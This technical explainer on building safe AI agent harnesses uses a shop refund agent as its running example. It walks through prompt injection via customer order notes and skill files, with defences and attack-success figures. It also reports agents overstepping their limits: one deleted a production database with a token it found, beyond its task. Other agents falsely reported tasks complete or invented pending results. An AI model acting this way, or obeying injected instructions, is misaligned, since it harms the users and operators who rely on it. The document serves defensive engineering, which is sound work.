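For a timed-out refund, the shop's message could be "This refund may have gone through. Do not issue another. Look up the order's payments, and report the refund as unconfirmed if none appears." The message shouldn't overstate what the harness can do. One of Li's harnesses told the model that it would check before allowing any identical retry, but the check couldn't detect pending requests. In runs with a pending request, GPT-6 Sol then asked the human operator for help 3% of the time, down from 12%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%.

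### Resuming after a crash or a pause

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent's state that the harness can restore later. Restoring it doesn't undo anything the agent did after it was saved. If the harness goes back to a checkpoint from before a refund, the history shows no refund even though the customer has the money.

In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a simulated bank that used reference numbers to detect repeated transfers. After each restore, the model generated a new reference number, so the bank accepted the transfer again. All ten trials with a restore produced a duplicate, and none of the ten without one did. They also surveyed 12 frameworks for building agents and found that none guaranteed a tool would act exactly once. A harness can avoid the problem by storing its keys and its record of completed actions outside the checkpoint.

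Resuming a run after a person's approval can cause a similar error. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes a test in which a tool ran once after the approval. When the testers resumed the run a second time with an edited decision, the tool ran again with the old value.

Many agent systems cannot resume interrupted work. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (2026) examined the code of 265 agent systems that need to keep their state and found that 37% lose it on an ordinary restart. Of 61 systems that run work in the background, 54 had no way to resume an interrupted run, although 28 of those 54 had saved their state.

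Agents also do worse after an interruption even when their work is intact. In *ContinuityBench*, Gulati (2026) interrupted GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash during tasks from three benchmarks and then had them continue from the same point. Average success fell from 41.7% to 28.0%. Some runs resumed with no earlier context, some with a structured summary, and some with the summary and a full history of actions. The summary alone did better than the summary with the history in 11 of 18 comparisons, so adding the history didn't reliably help.

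KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, studied what happens when a different agent takes over unfinished work. They interrupted a coding agent on 75 tasks, saved its work at 181 points, and passed it to three open models. Each model took over every saved piece of work four times, once with only the code and once each with the code plus a full log, a free-form summary, or structured notes.

With a log or notes, the new agent needed 20–59% fewer actions and tool results, and 42–63% fewer input tokens. The effect on success was less consistent. The full log raised the share of solved tasks by 6 to 15 percentage points, but the gains from notes were statistically significant for only one of the three models. When the first agent had left tasks unfinished, the new agent solved 14–24% of those tasks with the code alone and 24–28% with the most helpful extra material.

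A coding agent can inspect the files its predecessor changed, but the shop's payments and emails are in other systems, so the handover notes should list each order with its key and the payment system's confirmation number. The new agent also has to recognise repeated information. In a test reported in *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026), agents scored lowest when other agents sent duplicate reports.

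### Previews, reversals and limited access

A dry run shows what a call would do without doing it. The harness could show the employee all ten names and amounts before paying anyone, so they could spot a $380 refund that should be $38. A dry run wouldn't prevent a lost reply later, and an order's status could change between the preview and the payment.

A compensating action reverses the effect of an earlier one, for instance by reclaiming the second $38. But the customer may already have spent the money, and the reversal can time out or cancel the wrong payment. Li counts a duplicate as an error even if the agent later reverses it.

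Least privilege means giving the agent only the access its task requires. The shop could give the agent a credential that allows refunds of up to $200 on late orders and nothing else. The agent could still refund the same order twice, but it couldn't delete the order database.

In April 2026, an agent deleted a database belonging to PocketOS, which makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations and payments. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Crane identifies the agent as the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working on a task in the staging environment, a separate copy for testing, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page.

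Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, published its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Abdelwahab writes that the agent found an access token on the user's computer. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Nobody had told the agent to delete a database, but it used the token to send Railway a delete command as a step toward fixing an unrelated problem.

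Railway's website gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the agent used the API, which deleted the data immediately. The command also made the backups appear to be gone, and Crane reported them as deleted. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes a 30-hour outage. Railway later recovered all the data, added the 48-hour delay to its API and delayed the deletion of backups.

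The missing safeguards were a token limited to the staging environment and a delay before permanent deletion. Railway already offered tokens limited to one project or environment, but Abdelwahab acknowledges that the token creation process didn't make it obvious which one to choose. Idempotency keys and retry rules wouldn't have helped, because the agent made a single valid call and the API carried it out as designed. Removing a delete tool from the agent's list wouldn't have been enough either, because the agent sent the request with a general-purpose command and a token it had found.

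## Instructions hidden in tool results

Anyone who can write text that an agent reads can try to direct the agent, though nobody set out to trick the one that deleted PocketOS's database. Suppose the shop's customers can leave a note at checkout, and `lookup_order` returns the note along with the price and delivery dates. The customer behind order 4417 writes a note telling the reader to refund the full account. If the model treats the note as an instruction, it may refund everything the customer has ever bought, when the employee only wanted to refund $38 for one late parcel.

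This is prompt injection. `lookup_order` brings the attacker's text into the context, though a developer might consider the tool harmless because it only reads data. The refund calls that follow would fit the schema and refer to real orders.

Databases once had a similar weakness. Attackers typed commands into web forms, and the database ran them. Programmers can prevent this with prepared statements, which send the command and the form's contents separately, so the database never treats the contents as a command. A language model has no such separation. The harness labels the order note as a tool result, but the model receives the label, the note and the employee's request as tokens in one sequence. The model has learned in training to give tool results little authority, but this is only a tendency, and no software enforces it.

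The model can't ignore every instruction in a tool result. If a refund request times out, the error message may include an instruction to look up the payment before trying again, and the model should usually follow it. The model has to infer from context which text should affect its actions.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with a hidden instruction for an agent to forward a month of internal messages. The attacker doesn't need to pick a victim, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. Anthropic considers any agent exposed if it can both read private data and act for the user, as the shop's agent can.

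### What each defence can and can't do

Developers train models to follow the instruction hierarchy, a ranking of message roles. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the model against GPT-Red, an automated attacker, so that it resists malicious instructions while still completing legitimate tasks. On OpenAI's internal test of instructions planted in third-party content, the share of queries in which the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, cutting failures from about 1 in 27 to about 1 in 480. The model also resisted 99.99% of direct attempts by users to override system or developer instructions.

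Because OpenAI used GPT-Red for both training and testing, these figures may overstate how well the model resists other attackers. Adding more training attacks doesn't necessarily help. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a larger collection may contain the same attack many times.

The harness can also mark untrusted text to help the model recognize it, for example by placing each order note between labels that identify it as written by a customer. An attacker could write a fake closing label so that the rest of the note appears to come from someone else, but the harness can prevent this by choosing new random labels for each request. Even when the text is labelled correctly, the model may still obey an instruction in it.

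Anthropic uses classifiers, which are separate models that sort text or actions into categories, at two points. Probes inspect tool results before the model acts on them and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. In auto mode, the default permission setting in Claude Code, another classifier blocks tool calls that look dangerous. An attack has to get past both. In the shop, a note written like a refund policy might get past the probe, and the second classifier might not flag the refund because the agent's job is to issue refunds.

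A more structural defence separates planning from untrusted data. One model sees the employee's request and the tool descriptions, but never the order notes. It writes a fixed plan, such as "look up each order on the list, refund it if it arrived late, then email the customer". If a step requires reading a note, a second model without any tools reads it and returns a value in a narrow format, such as a date or a yes or no. The note can't add a refund to the plan, but it can still corrupt the value, for instance by giving a false delivery date. The method also doesn't suit tasks where the text is supposed to determine the next step, such as "read the customer's email and do what they ask".

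The harness can instead limit what the agent may do once it has read untrusted text. It records that a customer's note has entered the context, and from then on removes some tools or holds their calls for approval. The shop's checks on order numbers and refund amounts would keep working, and the harness could also restrict emails to the address on each order. An attacker could still get a refund for a listed order that arrived on time, unless the harness also checked the delivery date. Tighter limits also interfere with ordinary work. For example, requiring approval after the agent reads any customer's text would interrupt the employee constantly, because nearly every customer-service task involves reading something a customer wrote. Least privilege also helps, since an injected instruction can't use access that the agent doesn't have.

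### How often attacks succeed

An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An attack that works once in a thousand tries would probably fail against one inbox, but sending it to a thousand inboxes would produce one success on average.

The security company Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people write injection attacks, and builds a benchmark from the attacks that work on several models. The benchmark's scenarios cover coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen. Attackers try to steal or destroy data, compromise a system or move money. The table shows the estimated chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts.

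| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | | | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | | | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | | 27.0% |

OpenAI reported the figures for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic reported the rest, using a slightly different set of about 1,800 attacks. OpenAI tested a version of Astra with its safeguards on, while the Claude models ran without their injection probes. Models that were targets in the competitions also tend to do worse, because people tailored attacks to them. The small gap between Astra and Gemini therefore isn't informative, but the gap between Astra and its predecessor is large.

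Opus 5's rate rises a little more slowly than the formula predicts. With a 0.4% chance per attempt, fifteen independent attempts would have a 5.8% chance of at least one success, but the reported rate is 4.8%. Some scenarios are evidently harder to attack than others, and repeated attempts on those add little. Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable when operating a computer through its screen, where attackers succeeded within fifteen attempts 4.1% of the time. The rate was 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tool use, the category closest to the shop's agent.

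VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model released in February 2026, succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt when the model operated a computer through its screen. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had risen to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts on the same model succeeded.

Fixed benchmarks can also go out of date. *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, an article by The Decoder, gave Opus 5's rate on Gray Swan's test as 2.0% after fifteen attempts. Anthropic's later figure of 4.8% came from an expanded set with nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks, which probably explains at least part of the increase.

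Adaptive attackers, which learn from a model's responses, are a harder test. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker called Shade on 40 coding scenarios, using earlier Claude models as targets, and then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against newer models. It later built a stronger version with longer training and more varied attacks. These are Anthropic's results for models with reasoning turned on:

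| Model | Original attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, with probes | Scenarios breached with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

The percentages are shares of all attempts, and the last column counts scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. Opus 5 went from resisting 97% of attempts to 9% when only the attacker changed. Probes cut the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters, but with 200 attempts the attacker still succeeded in 36 scenarios, compared with 38 without probes. A probe that catches most attacks is much more useful if something also stops the attacker from trying again. Anthropic regards the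 test as very permissive because Shade trained on the same scenarios it was tested on. Real attackers usually don't know the target's exact set-up, and each attempt increases their risk of detection.

A safeguard against hacking also weakened protection against hidden instructions. When a classifier suspects that a request could help with hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in place of Fable 5.1. This happened with about 64% of requests in the stronger test. Every successful attack was on Opus 4.8, with none in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. This may overstate Fable 5.1's resistance, since the attacks that reached it were the ones that hadn't set off the classifier. Still, a developer who tests only the main model will miss weaknesses in any model that answers in its place.

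Results are better for agents that use a web browser. In late 2025, Anthropic reported that an attacker with 100 attempts per environment had a success rate of 8.0% against Claude Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. In the September 2026 tests, attackers had ten attempts in each of 110 environments. They succeeded in 2.64% of attempts against Fable 5.1 without safeguards and in none with auto mode. Even if those environments were a random sample, zero breaches in 110 would be compatible with a breach rate of up to about 2.7% of environments. The attacks were also developed against Opus 4.7, so the test doesn't show how well auto mode would resist attacks developed against it.

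Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports similar or better results than Opus 5 on every injection test it covers. It also reports that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. For the shop, it is safest to assume that an injected note will occasionally work, and to use ordinary code to limit what it could do.

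### Skill files and AGENTS.md

Some files are meant to instruct the agent. A skill is a set of instructions an agent loads for a particular kind of task, and `AGENTS.md` is a file of standing instructions for coding agents, usually kept with a project's code. OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive than earlier models to instructions in these files, and strongly recommends auditing skills and any other files the model can access for instructions that could influence its behaviour.

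OpenAI presents this as a side effect of better instruction following. Its example is an unclear or conflicting skill file that causes the model to pause and leave work unfinished. It suggests telling the model that the user's explicit instructions take precedence over a skill's. Developers can also ask the model to name the file and quote the passage whenever a skill makes it stop, ask for permission or depart from the user's request. If the shop had an old skill file requiring a manager's approval for all refunds, the employee could then see why the agent stopped after the lookups.

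The same sensitivity probably matters for security, although that is an inference from OpenAI's warning. Someone who can edit a skill file doesn't have to disguise an instruction as data, because the agent is supposed to follow the file. Training a model to distrust tool results may not help if it has learned to trust that file. An injected instruction could also have a lasting effect if it led the agent to change its own `AGENTS.md`, since later sessions would load the altered version.

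An audit should therefore cover who can write to these files as well as what they contain. The shop could keep them in a folder that the agent can read but not change, require a second person to review edits, and read any skill from an outside source before installing it. An agent that works on other people's code needs particular care, because each project may come with its own `AGENTS.md`.

### Telling a real update from an injected one

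Mid-turn steering makes it harder to tell who wrote an instruction. In a turn without steering, new text comes only from the model, the tools or the harness, so a message halfway through the refunds that appears to be from the employee must be fake. Once the employee can send corrections during the turn, such a message could be real.

Suppose the employee realises after the fourth refund that the shop has changed its policy, and writes that customers should now get their delivery charge back too. An order note could contain almost the same sentence, presented as an update from staff. Training the model to accept every interruption would make it easier to hijack, because it would follow both messages. A model trained to doubt interruptions might reject both and continue under the old policy, so the employee would find it harder to steer. If the model had only the wording to go on, training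 could reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. This follows from the design of steering rather than from measurements, but it suggests that the model needs reliable information about where each message came from.

The harness can provide that information because it can distinguish text that came from the employee's screen from text that came from a tool. It should deliver the employee's corrections through a channel that tool results can't enter. In practice, it accepts a correction only from the employee's logged-in session and adds it to the history as a separate message with the user role. Everything a tool returns stays in a tool result, whatever it contains. An email that appears to come from the employee is still a tool result if the agent found it in an inbox.

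A developer might undermine this by appending the employee's correction to the next tool result, since the harness has to send that to the model anyway. The correction would then have the lowest rank, and a model that learned to obey it there would have reason to obey other text in the same place. Copying tool output into an ordinary user message would also undermine it, because the order note would gain the employee's authority. Anthropic's interface sends tool results inside user messages, so the harness has to keep the note in the block marked as a tool result. The software that prepares the model's input also has to treat any imitation role marker in a note as ordinary text.

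Even with a separate channel for corrections, the model may follow the note instead of the employee's correction, since both end up in the same context. The employee might also paste a customer's email into a correction, which would send any instruction injected in the email through the trusted channel. But the harness can use the channel for its own checks without relying on the model. If the employee raises the refund limit from $200 to $250 through a control on their screen, the harness can change the limit in its code. Text in a note can't operate that control, so the harness would still refuse a payment above the limit.

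OpenAI tested agents by giving them a browsing task and access to a simulated message board filled with improper instructions, such as to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Its researchers revised the test repeatedly to provoke bad behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs. GPT-6 Astra engaged with the board in 27% of runs but never followed its instructions. A model that ignored all new instructions would also have scored zero, so the result doesn't show whether Astra can tell a false instruction from a genuine update.

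The shop could test the agent by sending the same harmless correction once through the employee's channel and once inside an order note. The agent should follow the correction in the first case and continue its original task in the second. Counting the errors in each case would show whether a new model or prompt had made the agent better at identifying the source, or only more obedient or more suspicious in general.

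## Tools that run in the background or from generated code

In the turns described so far, the model stops after requesting a tool and continues only when the harness returns the result. Two features remove that pause. With a background tool call, the model keeps working without waiting for the result. With programmatic tool calling, it writes a program that makes several calls, and it receives only what the program returns at the end. Both can save time, but the agent takes some actions without information it would otherwise have had.

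### How a background call works

Suppose the shop's `lookup_order` tool has to get delivery dates from the courier, which takes 20 seconds. An employee asks the agent to check orders 4417 and 4420, refund any that arrived late, and draft a general apology for the shop's website. The apology doesn't depend on the dates, so the agent can write it while the lookups run.

OpenAI's *Async tool calling* explains how to set this up. The developer adds `async: true` to the tool's definition, and the turn then goes like this:

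1. The model calls `lookup_order` twice. OpenAI's interface gives each call an identifier, its `call_id`.
2. The harness starts both lookups while the model continues.
3. The model writes the apology.
4. When a lookup finishes, the harness puts the result in a later request to the model, labelled with the original `call_id`.
5. The model reads the dates and calls `issue_refund` for any late order.

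The `call_id` is necessary because results can arrive out of sequence, sometimes long after the call. If the employee asks an unrelated question in the meantime, the harness continues from the newest response but keeps the old `call_id` on the result, because without it the model might not know which order was six days late.

The application has to keep track of unfinished jobs. (OpenAI's similarly named Background mode is a different feature, which runs the model's own text generation in the background.)

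In these steps, the harness decides when to deliver each result. A developer can also build a wait tool, which lets the model pause when it needs a result. The developer adds an argument called `task_handle` to the background tool, and the model fills it with a name for each job. The harness keeps a registry that links the names to the calls:

| Task handle | Original call | Job |
|---|---|---|
| `dates_4417_1` | `call_a` | Courier lookup for order 4417 |
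| `dates_4420_1` | `call_b` | Courier lookup for order 4420 |

When the model calls `wait_for_tasks` with both handles, the harness waits for only those two jobs. The model can request the lookups and the wait in the same output, so the harness has to register each job before processing a wait that depends on it. OpenAI also tells developers to keep every handle unique throughout the conversation. If the agent looked up order 4417 again under an old handle, the harness could find the finished job and report the new lookup as complete.

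The wait tool returns only a status, such as "completed", so the harness must deliver the lookup results first, each under its own `call_id`, and then the wait status. If the status came first, the model could resume with a status showing that both lookups had finished but without the dates it needs.

The agent can use the same mechanism to ask the employee a question. It might ask whether to refund the delivery charge too, and continue with the lookups until the answer arrives as the tool's result. The harness shouldn't complete the call when it displays the question, because the model still needs the answer. If the employee dismisses the question, the harness should return an explicit "no answer". OpenAI notes that GPT-6 Astra tends to ask questions while it works, even when it isn't prompted to.

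Background calls work with GPT-6 Astra and later models, and only for tools that the developer's application runs. Developers can build something similar for other models. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) describes a harness that waits a set time for a tool to finish. If the tool finishes in time, the harness returns the result as usual. Otherwise, it returns an interim result indicating that the tool is still running. When the tool finishes, the harness adds the real result in a system message, along with a job number that the harness assigned.

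That design would be risky for the shop. A customer's order note would arrive in a system message, which has the highest rank, so an instruction hidden in the note would be more likely to work. The same paper describes a safer alternative for this case, in which one tool starts the job and another fetches its status or result, so the note stays in a tool result.

### What can go wrong while a result is pending

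The model may invent a result that has not arrived yet. *AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked an agent to find the stock symbol for Alpha Tech, check the price and buy 20 shares. The agent requested the symbol, but before the answer came, it asked for the price of "ATGL", when the correct symbol was "ALPH". OpenAI's sample instructions for background calls tell the model to use the actual result and "never invent it".

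An agent can also act too early without inventing anything. Suppose it starts a refund in the background and emails the customer to confirm the payment. If the payment system then rejects the refund, the email is false and the agent can't take it back. The agent could safely have drafted the email while it waited, but it should have sent it only after the refund went through.

Pending jobs are also easy to forget. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent running Qwen3.7-Max that started a set of forecasting models in the background. It then ended its turn, promising to check the results when they were ready and asking what the user wanted next, even though it was running unattended. The harness killed the job, and the agent delivered nothing.

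A call can also end up in the background by accident. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a test in which a harness reported to the model that a command had timed out after three seconds. The command kept running, completed its side effect and held up the turn for 45 seconds. The paper's rule is that the harness should either kill a command that exceeds its time limit and report that it was killed, or move the command to the background, track it until it ends and report the outcome.

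Finally, a result can be correct when the tool produces it but out of date by the time the model reads it. Suppose a lookup finds that order 4417 has not been refunded. Before the result arrives, the employee refunds the order by hand. The agent then reads the old result and pays the customer again. A harness can reduce this risk by recording when each lookup read its data and checking the payment status again just before a refund. It can also use the registry to discard duplicates of results it has already delivered.

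### AsyncTool: several tasks with delayed results

*AsyncTool* (May 2026) measures whether agents can work on another task while they wait for a tool's result. The researchers combined 358 short tasks, such as renaming files or posting a comment, into 712 sets of two or three. The agent could make one call at a time. Each call first returned a message that the function was still running, and the real result arrived later. The steps within a task depended on each other, so the efficient approach was to switch to another task during each delay.

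GPT-4.1 did best of the 19 models, completing every task in 38.1% of the sets. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 32.4% and GPT-5 in 31.3%. These scores look low partly because one failed task makes the whole set count as a failure. GPT-4.1 completed 67% of the individual tasks. If its successes had been independent, it would have completed about 36% of the sets, close to the actual figure.

The delays made the tasks harder. Shi and colleagues also tested a few open models with immediate results. Averaged over the sets of two and three tasks, Llama-3.3-70B completed about 13% with immediate results and 5% with delayed ones, and Qwen2.5-7B fell from 13% to 6%. When the researchers lengthened the delay to two steps, ten of the twelve models they retested did worse, and GPT-4.1 dropped to 26.4%.

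Weaker models often made the next call in a task before the previous result had arrived. Some skipped a task and then reported that everything was complete. Others used a tool from one task in another, for example by trying to book a flight while processing data. Some small models switched between tasks frequently and still scored poorly. The models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of how GPT-6 Astra would do.

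### Async-RBench: results that change the plan

A late result can require an agent to revise finished work. *Async-RBench* (October 2026) tests this with a main agent that delegates parts of a task to subagents, which run the same model in separate workspaces. The main agent keeps working while their reports arrive one at a time. Zeng and colleagues adapted 200 tasks from five benchmarks and divided them equally among eight scenarios. The table gives the average score, out of 100, of the nine agents they tested.

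| Scenario | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Duplication and replay | A message that a job is complete arrives twice | 8.6 |
| Subagent failure | A subagent declines its share of a set of restaurant deliveries | 12.2 |
| Partial to complete | Some spreadsheet columns arrive before the full merged table | 21.3 |
| Delayed authority | The correct invoice details arrive after the agent has filed the invoice | 29.1 |
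| Conflicting results | New evidence arrives after the agent has ranked the causes of a slow database | 31.2 |
| Staleness and ordering | An old offer arrives after the agent has saved a newer agreement | 40.2 |
| Scope and dependencies | An audio track for a whole slideshow arrives after the agent has planned to add it to one slide | 57.5 |
| Resource stragglers | An important diagnosis is late, and fewer subagents can now run at once | 60.7 |

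The old offer is a useful test only if it arrives after the new agreement, which isn't guaranteed in ordinary use. The benchmark therefore has a controller that holds each report until the task reaches the right state. If that takes too long, the controller releases the report anyway so that the run doesn't get stuck.

Each task has what the researchers call an event response contract, which the agent can't see. It specifies how a good agent would respond to the report, in five parts:

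- **C**, the changes the agent must make
- **R**, the valid work it must keep
- **F**, the changes it must not make
- **V**, the checks it must run
- **O**, the outcome that must hold at the end

Each part gets a score from 0 to 1. The process score *P* is the average of C, R, F and V, leaving out any that don't apply. Each task has one report that counts, and the overall score for it is:

Dynamic Replanning Score = 100 × (*P* + O) / 2

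In one run, GPT-5.6 Terra was writing a research proposal when a report added requirements for speed and memory use. The agent included them (C = 1) and kept the original goals (R = 1), but it never properly checked the revised proposal (V = 0). The contract prohibited no changes, so F didn't apply. The final proposal met all the requirements (O = 1), so a test of the proposal alone would have missed the lack of a proper check. The process score was (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 2/3, and the overall score was 100 × (2/3 + 1) / 2, or about 83.3.

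Each agent attempted every task three times. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest average score, 45.1, followed by GPT-5.6 Terra with 39.7. Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest, 19.2. Programs written to give the right responses scored 96.4 or more, so the contracts could be satisfied. Three of the models scored between 3.7 and 16.1 when they had to continue without seeing the report, so the agents made some use of what they received.

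No agent scored above 18.5 on duplicates, which is surprising because the right response is usually to leave finished work alone. However, a run also gets zero if the agent finishes before the report arrives, so the averages combine runs where the agent mishandled the report with runs where it never saw it. The scenarios also use different tasks, which may not be equally hard. The result therefore doesn't establish that agents handle duplicates worse than stale information.

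The researchers also compared asynchronous delivery of the reports with batched delivery, in which the subagents still worked in parallel but the main agent received all their reports together at the end. Agents completed 29.7% of tasks with batched delivery and 26.0% with asynchronous delivery. The gap is small, but all nine agents did worse with asynchronous delivery, by between 1 and 6 percentage points. If the method made no difference and the nine comparisons were independent, all nine agents would do worse by chance about once in 512 times. The comparisons aren't fully independent, because the agents attempted the same tasks, but the pattern is still fairly good evidence that working ahead did some harm. Eight of the nine agents also used more tokens with asynchronous delivery.

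Some of the logs contain possible explanations. One agent gave its final answer while a subagent still had half of the required plans, and the shutdown cancelled that subagent. In another task, two agents had to recover a database from an encrypted log. With asynchronous delivery, they opened the database before any report arrived and filled in records based on assumptions, so one value was 100 instead of 150. The same two agents succeeded with batched delivery, after decoding the log first.

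Telling agents to replan didn't help much. The researchers instructed three agents to rebuild the rest of their plan after every report. Their scores rose by 2.6 to 3.5 points, and they made 7.5% to 10.2% more model calls. The study doesn't report whether the agents followed the instruction.

*Async-RBench* tests reports from subagents and doesn't use OpenAI's `async` setting or any GPT-6 model. A report from another agent can be wrong or incomplete in ways that a courier's delivery date usually isn't. Either kind of result can arrive late, more than once or out of date, but the scores don't predict how often GPT-6 Astra would mishandle a background lookup.

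Better instructions may reduce the harm. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) had teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents rebuild programs from working copies and their documentation. With few instructions, a team whose lead agent waited for each worker took 3.5 times as long as a single agent. A team whose lead kept working took 1.4 times as long but scored about 6 points lower. In the logs the researchers inspected, the lead often acted on partial results or finished before its workers did.

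Longer instructions, which told the lead to collect every report first, closed the gap in scores. They also removed most of the time saving, and the two kinds of team took 3.8 and 3.1 times as long as a single agent. The instructions also told the lead how to plan, build and check the program, so collecting the reports may not explain all the improvement.

### Letting a program make the calls

Suppose the employee wants to know which of last week's 500 orders arrived late. With direct calls, the model would have to request 500 lookups and read all the results. With programmatic tool calling, it can write a short program instead:

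```javascript
const orders = await Promise.all(
  ids.map(id => tools.lookup_order({ order_id: id }))
);
const late = orders.filter(o => o.days_late > 0);
text(JSON.stringify(late.map(o => [o.order_id, o.price])));
```

The program looks up every order in a list called `ids`, keeps the late ones and returns their numbers and prices. The other results never enter the model's context. As long as the program doesn't return the customers' notes, they stay out too, which removes one route for prompt injection.

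According to *Programmatic Tool Calling*, OpenAI runs the program on its own servers, in an isolated environment with no direct network access. When the program calls one of the developer's tools, it pauses, and the harness receives an ordinary tool call labeled as coming from a program. The harness runs the tool and returns the result, and the program continues. Every call still passes through the developer's code, so a limit on refunds works as before.

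However, the model doesn't look at each result before the program makes the next call. Suppose the program also issues the refunds, and `lookup_order` gives prices in cents while `issue_refund` expects dollars. The program would request a $3,800 refund for a $38 order and repeat the mistake on all the others. With direct calls, the model might notice the problem after the first lookup. It might also notice that one customer had already received a replacement, which a program that checks only delivery dates would miss.

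OpenAI recommends direct calls when any of these conditions apply:

- One call is enough, or the results are already small.
- Each result may change what the model decides to do next.
- An action needs approval.
- The answer has to preserve citations or original files.

It suggests direct calls by default for anything that writes data, and its sample instructions forbid actions with side effects inside a program. It also advises developers to check permissions on every call, make calls idempotent where possible, and require approval for high-impact actions whether or not they come from a program. The program's output and the model's closing message need separate tests because the program can return all the right orders while the message leaves one out.

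A developer uses the `allowed_callers` setting to choose which tools a program may call. The shop could allow programs to use `lookup_order` and keep `issue_refund` for direct calls. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes a setting with the same name, but only as guidance for Claude to call a tool in the permitted way. The harness should therefore check the label on each call and refuse a refund that comes from a program.

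Anthropic's version has other limits that affect control. It doesn't support strict mode for tools that a program calls, so the harness has to check the arguments itself. While a program waits for a result, the harness can reply only with tool results, so it can't include a correction from the employee in that reply. If a result takes more than about four minutes, the program gets a timeout error and Claude typically tries the call again. If a refund was waiting for an employee's approval, the employee could approve both the original request and the retry, so the harness needs to give both the same idempotency key.

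The savings depend on the task. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, with 75 project-management tools, programs cut billed input tokens by about 38% without changing accuracy. On customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, where the agent makes only one or two calls at a time, programs left scores unchanged and raised the cost by about 8%. The shop's refunds resemble those customer-service tasks, so a program suits the search through 500 orders better.

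*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared programs with direct calls on 309 questions from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. Programs did at least as well for 11 of 14 models, and raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 72.2% to 82.8%. The other three, all older OpenAI models, did much worse with programs because they wrote line breaks incorrectly, which made the programs crash. Programs also helped with long lists. Claude Sonnet 5 requested every item on lists of up to 70 with direct calls, but it completed a list of 100 only when it wrote a program.

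The tools in these tests only returned the arguments they received. The tests therefore measure whether a model can write the right calls, but not what happens when a result is unexpected, which is the main risk of using a program. In one example, a model had to find a circle's circumference and use it as the side of a square. Its program called the circumference tool but calculated the number itself instead of using the tool's result. This was harmless for a circle, but a program that made up delivery dates instead of using the ones it retrieved could refund the wrong customers.

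### When waiting is safer

Running a tool in the background saves time only if the agent has something else to do. If a lookup takes 20 seconds and drafting an apology takes 8, doing one after the other takes 28 seconds and doing both at once takes 20. The time saved is the shorter of the two. When the next step needs the result, the agent has no other work to do and loses no time by waiting.

Waiting is also safer before any action that the agent can't undo and that the pending result could affect. *Speculative Interaction Agents* (2026) applies this rule to agents that start calling tools before the user has finished giving instructions. The agent can later change or cancel a call, which also cancels any calls that depended on its output. It doesn't start irreversible calls until the request is complete. In the shop, the agent could start the lookups as soon as it has the order numbers,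 but it should hold each refund until it has read that order's dates, and each email until the refund has gone through.

An agent should also wait for every report before it combines them or gives its final answer, since the teams and subagents described above often failed by finishing too soon. For a list of ten orders, the harness could return all ten lookups together. This would take a few seconds longer, but the agent would not have to revise its plan as each result came in.

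The harness can enforce some of this without relying on the model. It can block an email about an order while the registry shows a pending refund for it, and it can hold back the closing message while any job is unfinished. Each wait needs a time limit, or one lost reply could keep the turn open indefinitely. If a refund is still pending at the limit, the agent should report it as unconfirmed and leave the email unsent.

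## Carrying reasoning from one turn to the next

At the end of a turn, the harness keeps the messages, tool calls and tool results for the model to use in the next one. Whether the model also gets its earlier reasoning depends on the provider and the settings. Suppose an employee asks the shop's agent which of ten orders arrived late enough for a refund. The agent takes "late" to mean more than five days after the promised date, looks up the orders and lists six, including order 4417, which was six days late. In the next turn, the employee writes "Refund them". The model can see its list, but it may no longer have its reasons for choosing those six orders.

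There are three designs:

| Design | What the model has after a lookup in turn one | What it has in turn two |
|---|---|---|
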